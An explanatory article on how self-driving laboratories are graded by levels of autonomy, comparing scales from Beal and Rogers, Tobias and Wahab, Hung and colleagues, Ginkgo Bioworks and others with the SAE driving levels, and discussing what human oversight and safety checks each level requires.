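# Levels of autonomy for self-driving laboratories

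## What a self-driving laboratory is, and what a level of autonomy measures

A self-driving laboratory (SDL) is a laboratory in which robots and instruments carry out experiments, and software processes the measurements, chooses the next experiments and instructs the machines to run them. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use SDLs for problems with a great many possible answers, such as finding the best conditions for a reaction. Since 2020, researchers have graded these laboratories on scales of autonomy, usually borrowing the levels used for self-driving cars. A level should indicate how much of the research people still do, and which parts.

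The idea of a self-driving laboratory (SDL) is older than the term. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the idea to two "robot scientists" that he and his colleagues built: Adam, which studied yeast genes, and Eve, which screened compounds for new drugs. Eve used the results of each round of tests to select the next, and King regards this as the architecture of the modern SDL.

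### The experimental cycle

Experimental research is a cycle. A researcher poses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it, runs the experiment, analyses the data and decides what to do next. They may repeat the experiment, change a variable, or drop the hypothesis and return to the question.

A person can do all six steps, and Adam is an early example of how many of them a machine can do. Its designers chose the subject, yeast functional genomics. Adam's software then represented competing hypotheses in logic and selected experiments to distinguish between them. Its robots ran those experiments, and the software interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Manual experiments later confirmed the conclusions, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026).

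Many SDLs cover less of the cycle than Adam did. People set the goal, such as the highest yield, and the search space, meaning the variables and the ranges of values that the laboratory may try. The software does only the experiment selection, picking which point in that space to test next. Its prediction that one untried combination will teach more or perform better than the others is hardly a hypothesis in the ordinary sense. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) lists this dependence on controlled search spaces as a limit of SDLs in general.

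A campaign is a series of experiments towards one goal. The loop is closed when designing, running and analysing experiments repeat without a person carrying data or decisions between the steps. King considers an automated laboratory self-driving only when its closed loop includes both selecting experiments and interpreting results.

### Automation and autonomy

In *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*, Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023) distinguish automation from autonomy, two words people often use interchangeably. Automation means that a process runs without human intervention. Autonomy means that the system uses feedback and adaptive decisions to determine how it acts. An automated machine needs exact instructions, while an autonomous one can work from a goal.

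*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) distinguishes automation from autonomy at large shared facilities such as X-ray and neutron sources, where visiting scientists get a few days of measuring time. A robotic sample changer running at 100 cycles a second would be highly automated, but it would have no autonomy if it followed a fixed script. If the sample degraded or the beam fluctuated, the script would keep running and fill the disks with data of no scientific value.

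Canty and colleagues point out that an autonomous platform can also include human agents, because a person sometimes does a task more efficiently than a robot. For example, software may choose an experiment that a technician then pipettes by hand. Automating more of a process does not make it autonomous, because a fully specified process leaves no decisions for the platform to make.

Researchers draw the line between automation and autonomy in different places. A controller that holds a reactor at a set temperature measures the temperature and corrects it. Canty and colleagues count such process control as autonomy at the level of a single task. Le Houx classes similar feedback, such as auto-focus, as automation on his scale, because the system has no model of the object it measures.

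### The parts of an SDL

Canty and colleagues built an SDL at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discover small, dye-like molecules, and its parts are fairly typical. The equipment includes a liquid handler, a robotic arm, a reactor that heats trays of 96 small wells, a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer (which separates and identifies the products), a plate reader and a lamp that imitates sunlight. Four programs, which the group calls agents, each control part of this equipment.

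The orchestration software sits above the agents and schedules their work. It sends an agent a short command, such as one to prepare a well plate, and the agent looks up the details in a database and works out the hardware instructions. The agent then reports success, a busy machine, an error that the platform can recover from, or an error that needs a person. Before each new task, the scheduler checks whether two jobs need the same agent at once and simulates the movement of plates to avoid gridlock. A fixed timetable would not work because the outcome of a reaction is unknown until the analysis, and an agent may then add unplanned purification steps. The group acknowledges that this flexibility makes a workflow harder to follow, since the finished version can differ substantially from the one its designer proposed.

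The last part chooses which experiments to run next. In the dye platform, machine-learning models predict which molecules will have the desired light absorption, solubility behaviour and resistance to fading, and each batch of measurements updates the models. Other laboratories use an optimisation algorithm over a fixed set of variables. A newer option is an agent built on a large language model. King's examples include Coscientist, a 2023 system that combined language models with internet search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks.

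*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent with much less freedom. A researcher approves a campaign and its limits. The agent then interprets results and requests measurements within those limits. Laboratory services validate and log every request, so the agent never controls the instrument directly. In a physical screen of oxidants, it ordered the measurements, flagged failed sample transfers and identified the best oxidant and loading. An independent analysis of the same signals gave the same ranking. In replays of stored data, when allowed enough measurements, the agent found the best condition earlier than random ordering would on average. Random ordering is easy to beat, so the replays are weak evidence of how the agent would compare with a chemist or a standard optimiser.

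Several other kinds of laboratory look similar from outside. Fox and Martens distinguish them by who directs the work:

- A single automated instrument, such as a liquid handler or a sequencer, removes manual steps, but people direct it experiment by experiment.
- A robotic workcell connects several instruments with robotic transport and scheduling, and runs a pipeline that people have defined.
- A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose customers send experiments over the internet, usually as code, and receive data back.
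- An SDL adds software that chooses each successive experiment towards a goal that a user has set.

The cloud laboratory is the easiest to misjudge, because its customers may never see the room where the experiment happens but still make every scientific decision.

### The levels for self-driving cars

Most laboratory scales derive from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It sorts driving features into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, mainly by whether a person or the system does each of three tasks: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, and taking over when something fails.

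| Level | Who drives | Who watches | Who takes over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (the system either steers or controls speed) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, on request | Limited |
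| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Any road that a typical driver could manage |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. Outside them, it must stop or hand over control. SAE International (2018) gives the example of a feature that works only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and on well-kept roads. A level means little without its domain, since driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed, enclosed tracks, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. SAE International (2021) therefore requires both the level and the domain to describe any feature at Levels 1 to 4 accurately.

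Laboratories have such domains whether or not anyone writes them down. The designers of the dye platform made concessions on air-sensitive reactions, for instance, and on temperatures outside 5–200 °C. Le Houx makes the idea explicit, and one of his boundaries is speed. The whole loop, from reading the detector to moving the equipment, must take no more than a tenth of the time in which the sample changes noticeably:

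$$\tau_{\text{loop}} \le \frac{t_{\text{dynamics}}}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa \ge 10$$

A scientist might want to follow a crack that grows at 1 micrometre per second, with a resolution of 100 nanometres. The crack advances by that distance in 100 milliseconds, so the loop has 10 milliseconds to finish. A slower system is outside its domain and must return control to a person. No person can steer an experiment at that pace either, so Le Houx describes what remains as passive monitoring.

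Level 3 is the dividing point on the car scale. Up to Level 2, a person watches the road the whole time. From Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop, so nobody needs to be ready to take over. At Level 3, the car drives and watches the road while its user may attend to other things, but the user must take over when the car issues a request. In the 2018 edition, the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after that request. SAE International assigns these roles by how the system is designed, not how the user behaves, so a user who has improperly fallen asleep at Level 3 is still the person who is supposed to take over. Evidence on how well people manage such handovers bears directly on what a person in the loop adds.

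A laboratory in the same position would run through the night and call someone when a needle clogs. Fox and Martens list clogs, precipitates and contamination as problems that experienced technicians handle routinely but that autonomous platforms can fail to handle. A stalled tray of samples can often be left longer than a car stopped in traffic, though a hot reactor may not be.

### Where the comparison with cars is weak

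SAE International's definition of the driving task excludes strategic decisions about whether, when and where to go. Those decisions belong to the user, even where navigation software handles part of them, so a Level 5 car still needs somebody to enter a destination. Researchers often can't specify what they are looking for in advance. The comparison with driving works reasonably well for a campaign to find the best oxidant for a known reaction, because people can state the target beforehand and recognise it when they find it. It works much less well when the question is what a gene does, or which problem deserves the next year of work. The car scale doesn't cover choosing the question and the hypothesis, so any laboratory scale that includes those choices extends beyond the SAE standard on which it was based.

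Laboratories also differ from one another more than roads do. Level 5 is defined by what a typically skilled driver can manage, but no typically skilled researcher could run both a yeast genetics laboratory and a neutron beamline. Canty and colleagues had to code the details of each instrument by hand because makers of laboratory equipment share few standards, and they warn that a controller built for flow chemistry may not adapt to batch chemistry. Le Houx finds that even scales written for laboratories fit shared facilities poorly, because they assume an owner who can take an instrument out of service to train an agent on it. A visitor to a shared facility has only 48 to 96 hours in all and needs an agent that works immediately.

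SAE International attaches cautions to its driving levels that laboratory scales tend to omit. The numbers label different divisions of labour, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the system to do, because no complete set of tests could establish the level. The standard avoids the words "autonomous" and "self-driving", partly because even the most advanced systems obey their users' commands. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), by contrast, lists five laboratory levels parallel to those for cars and treats moving up them as progress. Fox and Martens stay closer to SAE's position, remarking that a well-run Level 2 workcell may be worth more to an institution than a fragile Level 4 prototype.

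### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role rather than the machine's. A person is in the loop when the work cannot continue until they act or approve. A person on the loop watches and may step in, but the work continues if they don't. When people are out of the loop, the work continues without anyone approving it, watching it or stepping in.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in SDLs, describes levels that cover much of this range. At the lower levels, operators make every safety-critical decision and the software only advises. At the middle levels, the laboratory runs by itself within a constrained domain and calls on people when it nears the limits of that domain or encounters something new. At the higher levels, people monitor the laboratory and handle exceptions.

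In the same laboratory, a researcher can be in the loop for one decision but not for another. The oxidant agent could not start until a researcher approved the campaign, but it then chose individual measurements without further approval. The terms are also used loosely. Le Houx describes his Level 4 as "in-the-loop" although the person there holds a veto over significant deviations, which is closer to being on the loop because nobody has to exercise it. Any claim that a person is in the loop therefore needs to specify which decision it covers and whether the system proceeds if the person doesn't respond.

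### What to measure, and how high to go

Researchers disagree about what a level of autonomy should measure. Le Houx measures how much of the thinking has moved from the operator to the system, and excludes mechanical complexity and the amount of data. Fox and Martens give Level 3 to laboratories that people operate remotely through software while still deciding the experimental strategy themselves. On Le Houx's scale, Level 3 begins when the system itself finds and targets features of scientific interest. For the top level, *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) requires a system to demonstrate its authority to act, its use of feedback, its recovery from faults and the constraints on it; a plan from a language model is not enough. The same laboratory could therefore score high on one of these measures and low on another.

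The other disagreement is about how autonomous a laboratory should be. King looks towards machines that could automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, the goal of the Nobel Turing Challenge. Canty and colleagues hold that the right degree of autonomy depends on the purpose, because autonomy lets a platform explore unfamiliar chemistry but makes it harder to manage and scale and lowers its raw throughput. Le Houx accepts full autonomy as an aspiration for laboratories that own their equipment, but calls it an unacceptable operational risk at a national facility, where failures are costly and every visitor brings a different experiment.

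## One scale of six levels, from manual work to full autonomy

The most direct way to measure a laboratory's autonomy is to give it a single number that rises as machines take over more of the handling and more of the thinking. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) proposed such a scale for laboratories that redesign living cells. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) restated much the same scale for chemistry, materials science and biology together.

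Beal and Rogers asked why engineering organisms was still slow, manual work when electrical and mechanical engineers had automated so much of theirs. They argued that those engineers work through well-understood steps in a tightly managed environment, which living cells don't allow. A laboratory would need machines that can cope with the unexpected, which is what they mean by autonomy. They adapted the SAE levels by treating the researcher as the driver, the equipment as the vehicle and the desired organism as the destination. They treated reagents and instruments from outside suppliers like petrol for a car, so buying them doesn't make a laboratory less autonomous.

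The levels can be compared on a single task, in which a chemist tries to raise the yield of a reaction (the share of the starting material that ends up as product) by changing the temperature, the time and the amount of catalyst. Beal and Rogers describe what the machine takes over at each level but say little about what can go wrong, which depends mostly on who looks at the sample and when.

### Levels 0 to 2: a person chooses every experiment

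At Level 0 the chemist does essentially everything, including choosing 80 °C, two hours and 5 milligrams of catalyst, weighing, heating, measuring the product and deciding what to try next. The chemist also has to watch all of it. If a misread balance puts 50 milligrams in the flask, no check prevents the error. But the mistake spoils only one flask, and the chemist is there and may notice a strange colour or sudden froth. Beal and Rogers put most work in most laboratories at this level. Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells automated laboratories, made the same judgement five years later in *What is an autonomous lab?* (2025).

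At Level 1 a machine helps with one laborious task. A pipetting robot might fill 96 vials with different amounts of catalyst while the chemist does something else. The chemist still picks all 96 recipes, loads the bottles, sets up the robot for the job and reads the results. The chemist now does most of the checking during set-up, because a simple robot draws from a position in a rack and can't identify the bottle there. If someone has swapped the catalyst and the solvent, the robot will fill all 96 vials incorrectly.

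At Level 2, the software works out details that the chemist has not specified. If the chemist asks for four temperatures and six amounts of catalyst, the software determines the volumes, the order of the steps and the layout of the vials. It may also go through a checklist and warn that the catalyst bottle holds too little for the last row. These tasks require calibrated instruments, standard formats and a good deal of laboratory know-how in machine-readable form.

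The chemist still chooses the experiments and judges the results, and now also has to watch for problems the checklist leaves out. For example, catalyst that has been left open in damp air can look much like fresh catalyst. It passes every check and goes into the vials, and the chemist discovers the problem only after a series of poor yields, if at all.

Beal and Rogers found Level 2 tools in each of the four stages of genetic engineering (design, build, test and learn), including Beal's own package for analysing cell measurements, TASBE Flow Analytics. These tools depend on a lot of manual work. For example, Cello, which designs genetic circuits from a description of their intended logic, works well largely because its creators compiled a library of carefully measured parts. Beal and Rogers rate that work as Level 1 at best.

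### Level 3: the machine closes the loop

Beal and Rogers treat Level 3 as the major transition on the scale. At this level, the machine runs several cycles of experiments without intervention, begins to interpret routine results, and alerts people only when it finds an anomaly or finishes a batch. To reach Level 3, every component must already be at Level 2 and must respond to results from the others. For example, if the machine tries to build a design and fails, it should at least not propose the same design in the next round.

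For the reaction, the chemist chooses yield as the goal and sets the search space, for example 40 to 110 °C, ten minutes to six hours, and 1 to 10 milligrams of catalyst. The machine then picks a recipe, mixes and heats it, measures the product and picks the next recipe. The physical steps differ between laboratories. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes Ada, which makes thin films for solar cells. Ada prepares an ink, spins it onto a surface, heats the film, photographs it, takes a spectrum, measures conductance and calculates how easily charge moves through the film. The cycle ends with Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that use the results so far to choose the next experiment.

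The choice works as follows. A statistical model takes the recipes that the laboratory has already run and predicts the yield of each recipe that it hasn't, with a margin of uncertainty around every prediction. The margin is narrow close to earlier experiments and wide far from them. Suppose recipe A resembles several earlier runs, and the model predicts a yield of 70 ± 2 per cent. Recipe B is hotter and further from anything in the data, and the prediction is 62 ± 8. One common rule scores each recipe by adding twice the uncertainty to the prediction:

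$$\text{score} = \text{predicted yield} + 2 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Recipe A scores 70 + 4 = 74 and recipe B scores 62 + 16 = 78. The machine runs B, although the model predicts a better result for A.

Trying B first is sensible because another run close to A would mostly confirm what the model already predicts, while B has a fair chance of beating A. If B then comes in at 58, its margin shrinks to perhaps ± 1, its score drops to 60, and A goes next. A person chooses the factor of two. With a factor of 1, A would have scored 72 and B 70, and the two recipes tie at a factor of one and a third. Whoever sets the factor decides how readily the laboratory tries uncertain recipes, probably without thinking of it as a safety setting.

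The rule gives a recipe a higher score when the model is less certain about its yield. Take a recipe C at the far corner of the search space: 110 °C for six hours with 10 milligrams of catalyst. Nobody has tried anything like it, so the model predicts a mediocre yield of 50 ± 15. Its score is 80, which beats both A and B. The score accounts only for yield and uncertainty about yield, not for pressure in a sealed vial, toxic fumes or a reaction that heats itself faster than the equipment can cool it. Unless someone adds a term for those hazards or a separate check on the chosen recipe, only the edge of the search space can keep the machine away from C. The chemist who set that edge therefore also set the safety limit, before anyone had data from the region.

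Drawing it well is harder than it looks. People usually set a range for each variable separately, and each range may be harmless. The chemist may know that 110 °C is fine for ten minutes and that six hours is fine at 60 °C, and still have no idea what happens after six hours at 110 °C. The problem grows with the number of variables. If recipes are spread evenly over *n* ranges, the share with at least one variable in the top or bottom tenth of its range is

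$$1 - 0.8^{\,n}$$

For three variables that is about 49 per cent, and for ten it is about 89 per cent. With many variables, nearly every recipe is close to some limit, so a carelessly chosen limit affects many recipes.

Beal and Rogers give two examples of Level 3 from chemistry: a system for organic synthesis that Granda and colleagues reported in 2018, and the mobile robotic chemist that Burger, Cooper and colleagues reported in 2020. The mobile robot's task was to search ten variables for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis and Prospect of Its Application* describes it as a robot arm on a wheeled base, about 1.75 metres tall and weighing 430 kilograms, that can work for 21.6 hours on one charge. It used laser scanning and touch to find its way between eight workstations, where it weighed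 solids, dispensed liquids and loaded samples for analysis. As Tobias and Wahab put it, its designers automated the researcher instead of the instruments.

The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found improved photocatalysts. Just three settings for each of the ten variables would give 59,049 possible recipes. The robot tried only about 1% of that number, so the campaign's value depended on choosing recipes well. The software chose them in batches by Bayesian search, without any model of chemical theory, so it could identify a mixture that worked but could not represent why it worked.

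On average the robot completed an experiment every 17 minutes around the clock, so a chemist who wanted to approve each recipe would have had to be constantly available. Level 3 doesn't require this speed, however. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a robot that Kanda and colleagues used to improve the growth of retinal cells from stem cells. In 111 days it tested 143 of some 200 million possible conditions, about nine a week, and improved the cells' pigmentation score by 88 per cent over the best manual cultures. A biologist could have reviewed each condition before it ran with little delay to the campaign, so the pace of the work isn't always the reason for leaving people out of experiment selection.

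At Level 3, people mainly monitor alarms, and somebody has to decide beforehand what should set one off. A clogged needle is easy to detect, but a worn seal that lets a little solvent escape from every vial may lower all the yields by a few per cent without making any single result strange enough to raise an alarm.

Wrong measurements do more damage here than at the lower levels because they influence which experiments the machine runs next. Suppose an air bubble in the detector makes recipe B's yield read 85 when it is really 60. The model raises its predictions for similar recipes, and the machine spends its next dozen runs on them before anyone looks. A chemist with 96 results on a screen might have spotted the odd point and repeated the measurement. A falsely low reading is worse in one respect. If the bubble makes an excellent recipe read 20, the machine moves away from that recipe and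 may never return, and the final results won't show that it missed anything.

Level 3 systems also predate the current enthusiasm for SDLs. Tobias and Wahab judge that a system from 1988 meets the criteria. It performed almost exactly the chemist's task. A robot arm moved the materials, a spectrophotometer followed the reaction between phosphotungstic acid and various drug molecules, and the system raised the yield by adjusting the reaction time or the amount of acid.

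### Level 4: the machine designs its own tests

Beal and Rogers define a Level 4 system as one that does the job of a laboratory assistant. It carries out all the protocols and routine analysis, while people interpret the data in light of the goal and adjust the plan.

Suppose yields fall above 90 °C, and the chemist wants to know whether the heat breaks down the catalyst or the product. The machine writes protocols to distinguish between these explanations, such as heating some finished product without catalyst, and heating the catalyst before adding it to the reaction. It runs both and reports that the catalyst breaks down. The chemist then decides whether to look for a more heat-stable catalyst or run the reaction at 85 °C.

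The limits that protected the Level 3 laboratory offer less protection here, because they restricted three settings of a familiar procedure and now the procedure itself is new. A catalyst that is harmless in solution may catch fire when a machine heats it dry, even at a temperature well within the permitted range. If nobody reads the protocol before its first run, any mistake in it will affect the sample before a chemist can catch it.

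Beal and Rogers write that Adam and Eve, the robot scientists from King's group, "arguably" reach this level. *The Automation of Science* (King and colleagues, 2009) reported Adam's results, and *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains how Adam got them. Biologists knew that yeast must have certain enzymes, because the reactions they drive take place there, but did not know which genes code for them. Adam's software listed such enzymes from its model of yeast metabolism. For each one, it looked up genes that code for the same enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that the matching yeast gene codes for that enzyme.

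To test a hypothesis, Adam took a strain of yeast that lacked the gene and fed it a nutrient involved in the reaction or one close to it. If the hypothesis was right, the nutrient should alter the growth of this strain differently from the growth of ordinary yeast. The expected differences were small, so the design had to be careful. The team's *Supporting Online Material* describes 96-well plates with 24 wells for each of four combinations (ordinary or altered yeast, with or without the nutrient), arranged to even out the effects of position on the plate. The team considered such designs impractical by hand. Adam could set up as many as 1,000 individual experiments in a day, and a typical one ran for four days.

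Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its results supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. Another six already had good support in the published literature, and the team treated them as a check on the method. Adam's own evidence for one of those six was weak, so it had arguably missed a correct answer. The manual experiments that followed covered three hypotheses, all about the same enzyme. A public database had already linked one of the three genes to that enzyme, so the manual experiments directly tested only two of the 12 new findings. The other ten rested on Adam's growth data. The work is still a real contribution to biology, but it has less independent confirmation than the usual summary suggests.

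One of the 20 went wrong. Adam predicted that a gene called BCY1 codes for the enzyme glutaminase. All 11 nutrients expected to affect the altered strain did so, and the statistical evidence was strong. But biologists already had good evidence that BCY1 helps to regulate other enzymes, which alone could explain the differences in growth. Adam's model of yeast left out that kind of regulation, so its software did not evaluate this explanation. The gene may do both jobs, a possibility the team left open. People noticed the problem by going through the literature gene by gene. Repeating the growth experiments would have made Adam's conclusion look firmer without revealing the other explanation.

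At Level 4, people have to watch the reasoning as well as the equipment. Sparkes and colleagues concede that a person notices flawed plasticware, a faulty instrument or a misplaced plate more easily than Adam does. Adam could run unattended for a few days, but its builders thought a technician should stay nearby.

People had also done a lot before Adam started. Biologists at Cambridge helped to build its model of yeast metabolism and designed the growth media and conditions, according to the University of Cambridge. The team corrected the model by hand where they noticed that it conflicted with the database. To show that Adam could repeat the whole cycle, they gave it a problem with a known answer, the gene functions in one amino-acid pathway. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains that the aim there was to choose experiments that would identify the right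 genes at the lowest total cost. Unlike the yield rule, this method selects experiments to rule out hypotheses, so a recipe with a disappointing result can be as useful as one with a good result.

Adam fits the description of Level 4 only roughly. In Beal and Rogers's 2020 definition, people interpret the data against the goals, but Adam drew conclusions about its hypotheses without human help. Sparkes and colleagues reject the label "laboratory assistant" for Adam because assistants don't generally form hypotheses or decide how to test them. Tobias and Wahab's 2025 definition of Level 4 is closer to what Adam did. A scientist supplies the first hypotheses, goals and plans, and the machine revises the hypotheses as results come in.

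### Level 5: goals in, results out

At Level 5, the researcher becomes a manager who sets goals and receives results. The chemist might ask only for a cheaper way to make the compound. The machine could decide that yield is the wrong target and change the solvent or the whole route.

This removes the protection a Level 3 laboratory relies on. When the machine chooses what to vary and how far, it sets the limits of its own search, unless people fix some of them from outside and prevent it from changing them. The chemist sees nothing until the end, so any failure can reach the sample before the chemist notices it. The most likely failure is that the machine correctly follows a carelessly worded request. For example, if the chemist asks only for a cheap route, the machine might choose one that is cheap because it leaves traces of a toxic metal in the product.

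Accounts differ on what remains for people to do. Beal and Rogers mention setting goals and receiving results. Tobias and Wahab add maintenance and restocking, and describe the laboratory as in charge while people serve its needs. Upkeep is important because the technician who changes a filter may be the only person who enters the room that week. At the top level of a separate scale that Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz published in 2024, robots and AI systems even maintain themselves and manage safety, according to *Study*, a news release from their university (DeFusco, 2024).

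Beal and Rogers thought Level 5 might well need rather sophisticated artificial intelligence. Even if some levels proved unreachable, they expected the scale to help people assess existing systems and find what was limiting productivity. In mid-2025, Tobias and Wahab wrote that no laboratory had reached Level 5.

### The same number on other scales

Several groups have built ladders that look like Beal and Rogers's and work differently. Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, drew up theirs, L0 to L5, after surveying researchers about what they wanted to automate. They divide laboratory work into five activities. Process execution is the physical work. Data analysis means standard calculations that need no knowledge of the context, and data interpretation means the judgements that do. Decision-making settles the next step. Communication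 carries information between all of these, for example from an instrument to the software that plans the next run. The least automated activity sets the level of the whole:

$$L = \min(L_{\text{execution}},\ L_{\text{analysis}},\ L_{\text{interpretation}},\ L_{\text{decision}},\ L_{\text{communication}})$$

One example is a project that searched for better ways to charge and discharge batteries. Four of its five activities, including interpretation and decision-making, met the standard for L3. The fifth, communication between the steps, fell short because people had to put the cells into the test machine, start and stop the cycling, and decide when the experiment was complete. The project therefore counts as L2. An automated test stand for battery electrolytes does reach L3, because the entire workflow runs by itself and people only top up the liquids.

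The scale that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed runs from A1 to A5 and is mostly about robots, which is understandable because the group builds a mobile robot for chemistry laboratories (UNC-Chapel Hill, *Laboratory Automation*). At A1 a machine does single tasks, and at A2 it does several in a row under supervision. At A3 robots manage a whole experiment and people deal with the unexpected. At A4 the robots also set up the equipment and respond to unusual conditions. DeFusco treats AI that chooses experiments as a further advance, beyond physical tasks. A robot that only repeated one fixed experiment could apparently qualify for A3.

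Ginkgo Bioworks has a scale with the same six numbers as Beal and Rogers but defines the levels very differently. Its Level 1 is equipment that runs one protocol from end to end, and its Level 2 is equipment that runs tens of protocols at once. At Level 3, scientists still analyse the data and plan the experiments, but they can submit a plan in ordinary language, and an AI agent turns it into work for the robots. At Level 4, they give the agent a research direction or a key hypothesis, and the agent makes the plan. Level 5 divides the work between people and machines in the same way, but the laboratory can handle the large majority of experiments in its field, which the company estimates would take more than 100 pieces of equipment in one set-up. Ginkgo sells such set-ups, so it has an interest in defining the top level this way, but covering such a wide range of experiments is a real obstacle,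 and the other scales do little to measure that range.

| Scale | What moves a laboratory up | What Level 3 means | What people still do at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beal and Rogers, 0–5 | The machine takes over more of the research cycle | The machine runs several cycles and calls people for anomalies | Set goals, receive results |
| Tobias and Wahab, 1–5 | The machine takes over more of the research cycle | The machine learns from one cycle to design the next | Set goals, receive results, maintain and restock |
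| Hung and colleagues, L0–L5 | The least automated of five activities improves | Software interprets and decides; people step in as necessary | Step in as necessary |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, in DeFusco, A1–A5 | Robots handle more of each experiment | Robots manage a whole experiment; people handle surprises | No upkeep or safety management |
| Ginkgo Bioworks, 0–5 | Less programming by people, then less planning, then wider coverage | An agent turns a scientist's plan into robot work | Set a research direction or key hypothesis |

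The same laboratory can get different levels on different scales. In an invented example, a chemist types a request to test 24 recipes, an AI agent translates it for the robots, and the robots run all 24 and return the yields. Ginkgo would call this Level 3, and the robots would probably earn an A3. Beal and Rogers would have to rate it Level 2, because the chemist decides what happens after each batch. Hung and colleagues could rate it L2 at most, because a person interprets the results and makes the decisions.

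In the other laboratory, an algorithm picks every recipe, and a technician mixes and heats the vials by hand. This laboratory doesn't fit any level on Ginkgo's scale, because machines on that scale begin to plan experiments only at Level 4, when robots already do all the handling. It would rank very low on the robot scale. It could qualify as Level 2 on Tobias and Wahab's scale, which they define by the automation of at least one intellectual part of research.

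Suppose a university required extra safeguards at "Level 3 and above" to cover laboratories where software chooses the experiments. Under Ginkgo's definitions, the rule would apply to the laboratory where the chemist chose everything but not to the one where the algorithm did. Tobias and Wahab also describe a scheme that scores the robots and the decisions separately, which would at least distinguish these two laboratories.

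### The case for a single scale

Supporters of a single scale can reply that the confusion comes from having five. If everyone used the same definitions, a funder, a journal editor or a safety officer could learn something from "Level 3" that they can't learn from "self-driving", since people apply that word to anything from the 1988 robot to Adam. Hung and colleagues offer their scale as a shorthand for what a laboratory can do, and most of the people who need such a shorthand will never read a methods section.

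A scale can also show where a field is stuck. Beal and Rogers rated each stage of genetic engineering by the highest level a laboratory could reach with publicly available tools. Design, building, testing and learning all had some tools at Level 2. The gaps were in configuration and curation, which accounts of the cycle usually leave out. Configuration means using the output of one stage to set up the next. Curation means putting protocols, inventories and background knowledge into machine-readable form.

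According to Beal and Rogers, manual work between existing machines was much of what kept most laboratories from Level 3. They called for a standard format for protocols, software to help biologists with curation, and more tools that use shared formats. Beal, who co-authored papers on one such standard, has a stake in these recommendations, but the scale did turn a vague complaint about slow progress into specific things to build.

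DeFusco mentions a third use, helping to establish safety protocols, without giving an example. For the chemist's reaction, such protocols could work as follows. Up to Level 2, the person who starts each run checks the set-up. At Level 3, a second person approves the search space, including the combinations at its corners, before the campaign begins. At Level 4, somebody reads each new protocol before its first use. At Level 5, the machine has no access to the settings that fix its outer limits. The scale is useful here because what needs checking changes from one level to the next, and a laboratory that moves up without changing its checks will inspect the wrong thing.

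The effect of such rules depends on how the level is calculated. Hung and colleagues take the minimum, which prevents a laboratory from claiming a high level because of its most advanced component, but can mislead about safety. A rule that began at L3 would exempt the battery project, where software already decided what to test. People loaded every cell there and could have stopped the work, which is some safeguard, but a person who loads cells isn't necessarily judging whether the next test is a good idea. A safety officer needs to know how much freedom the most autonomous part of the laboratory has, and the minimum can hide this.

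Beal and Rogers treat a system's scope as independent of its level. A system may cover one step of a workflow or most of it, and it may run a single test protocol or a wide range. The 1988 robot adjusted the time or the amount of one reagent, and the mobile robotic chemist searched across ten variables, yet both count as Level 3. Beal and Rogers describe the high-level demonstrations of their day as fragile, narrow and expensive to prepare, and compare them to self-driving cars on a closed test course.

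Hung and colleagues also leave the scope open. Their levels can describe a whole programme of discovery or one small process within it, so a laboratory can raise its level by defining the system more narrowly. The electrolyte test stand is L3 on its own, but it may not be if the system includes the people who decide which electrolytes are worth studying.

An SAE level needs a stated domain for the same reason, and a laboratory's domain has to include the materials it can use. A Level 4 machine that can use only harmless yeast and a short list of nutrients may need less supervision than a Level 2 workcell that will handle any reagent a customer sends.

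## Separate scales for the robots and for the decisions

Some researchers grade a laboratory's physical work and its decisions separately. A laboratory where robots carry out a chemist's plan and one where a technician carries out an algorithm's plan are both partly autonomous, but a single number can't show how they differ. Separate grading goes back to human-factors research, the study of how people and machines work together.

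### Four functions instead of one level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer grades each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. This revised the approach of an earlier, widely cited single scale of ten levels, which Sheridan had co-written.

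In a chemistry laboratory, a plate reader gathers information, software turns its signal into a yield, an algorithm chooses the next recipe, and a pipetting robot makes it. A laboratory can have any one of these without the others.

The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. The main criteria are the effects on the people who work with the machine: their workload, their awareness of what is going on, complacency and loss of skills. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can add the job of coordinating with the machine. A technician who stops pipetting may start clearing jams, and no longer sees whether a solution has gone cloudy.

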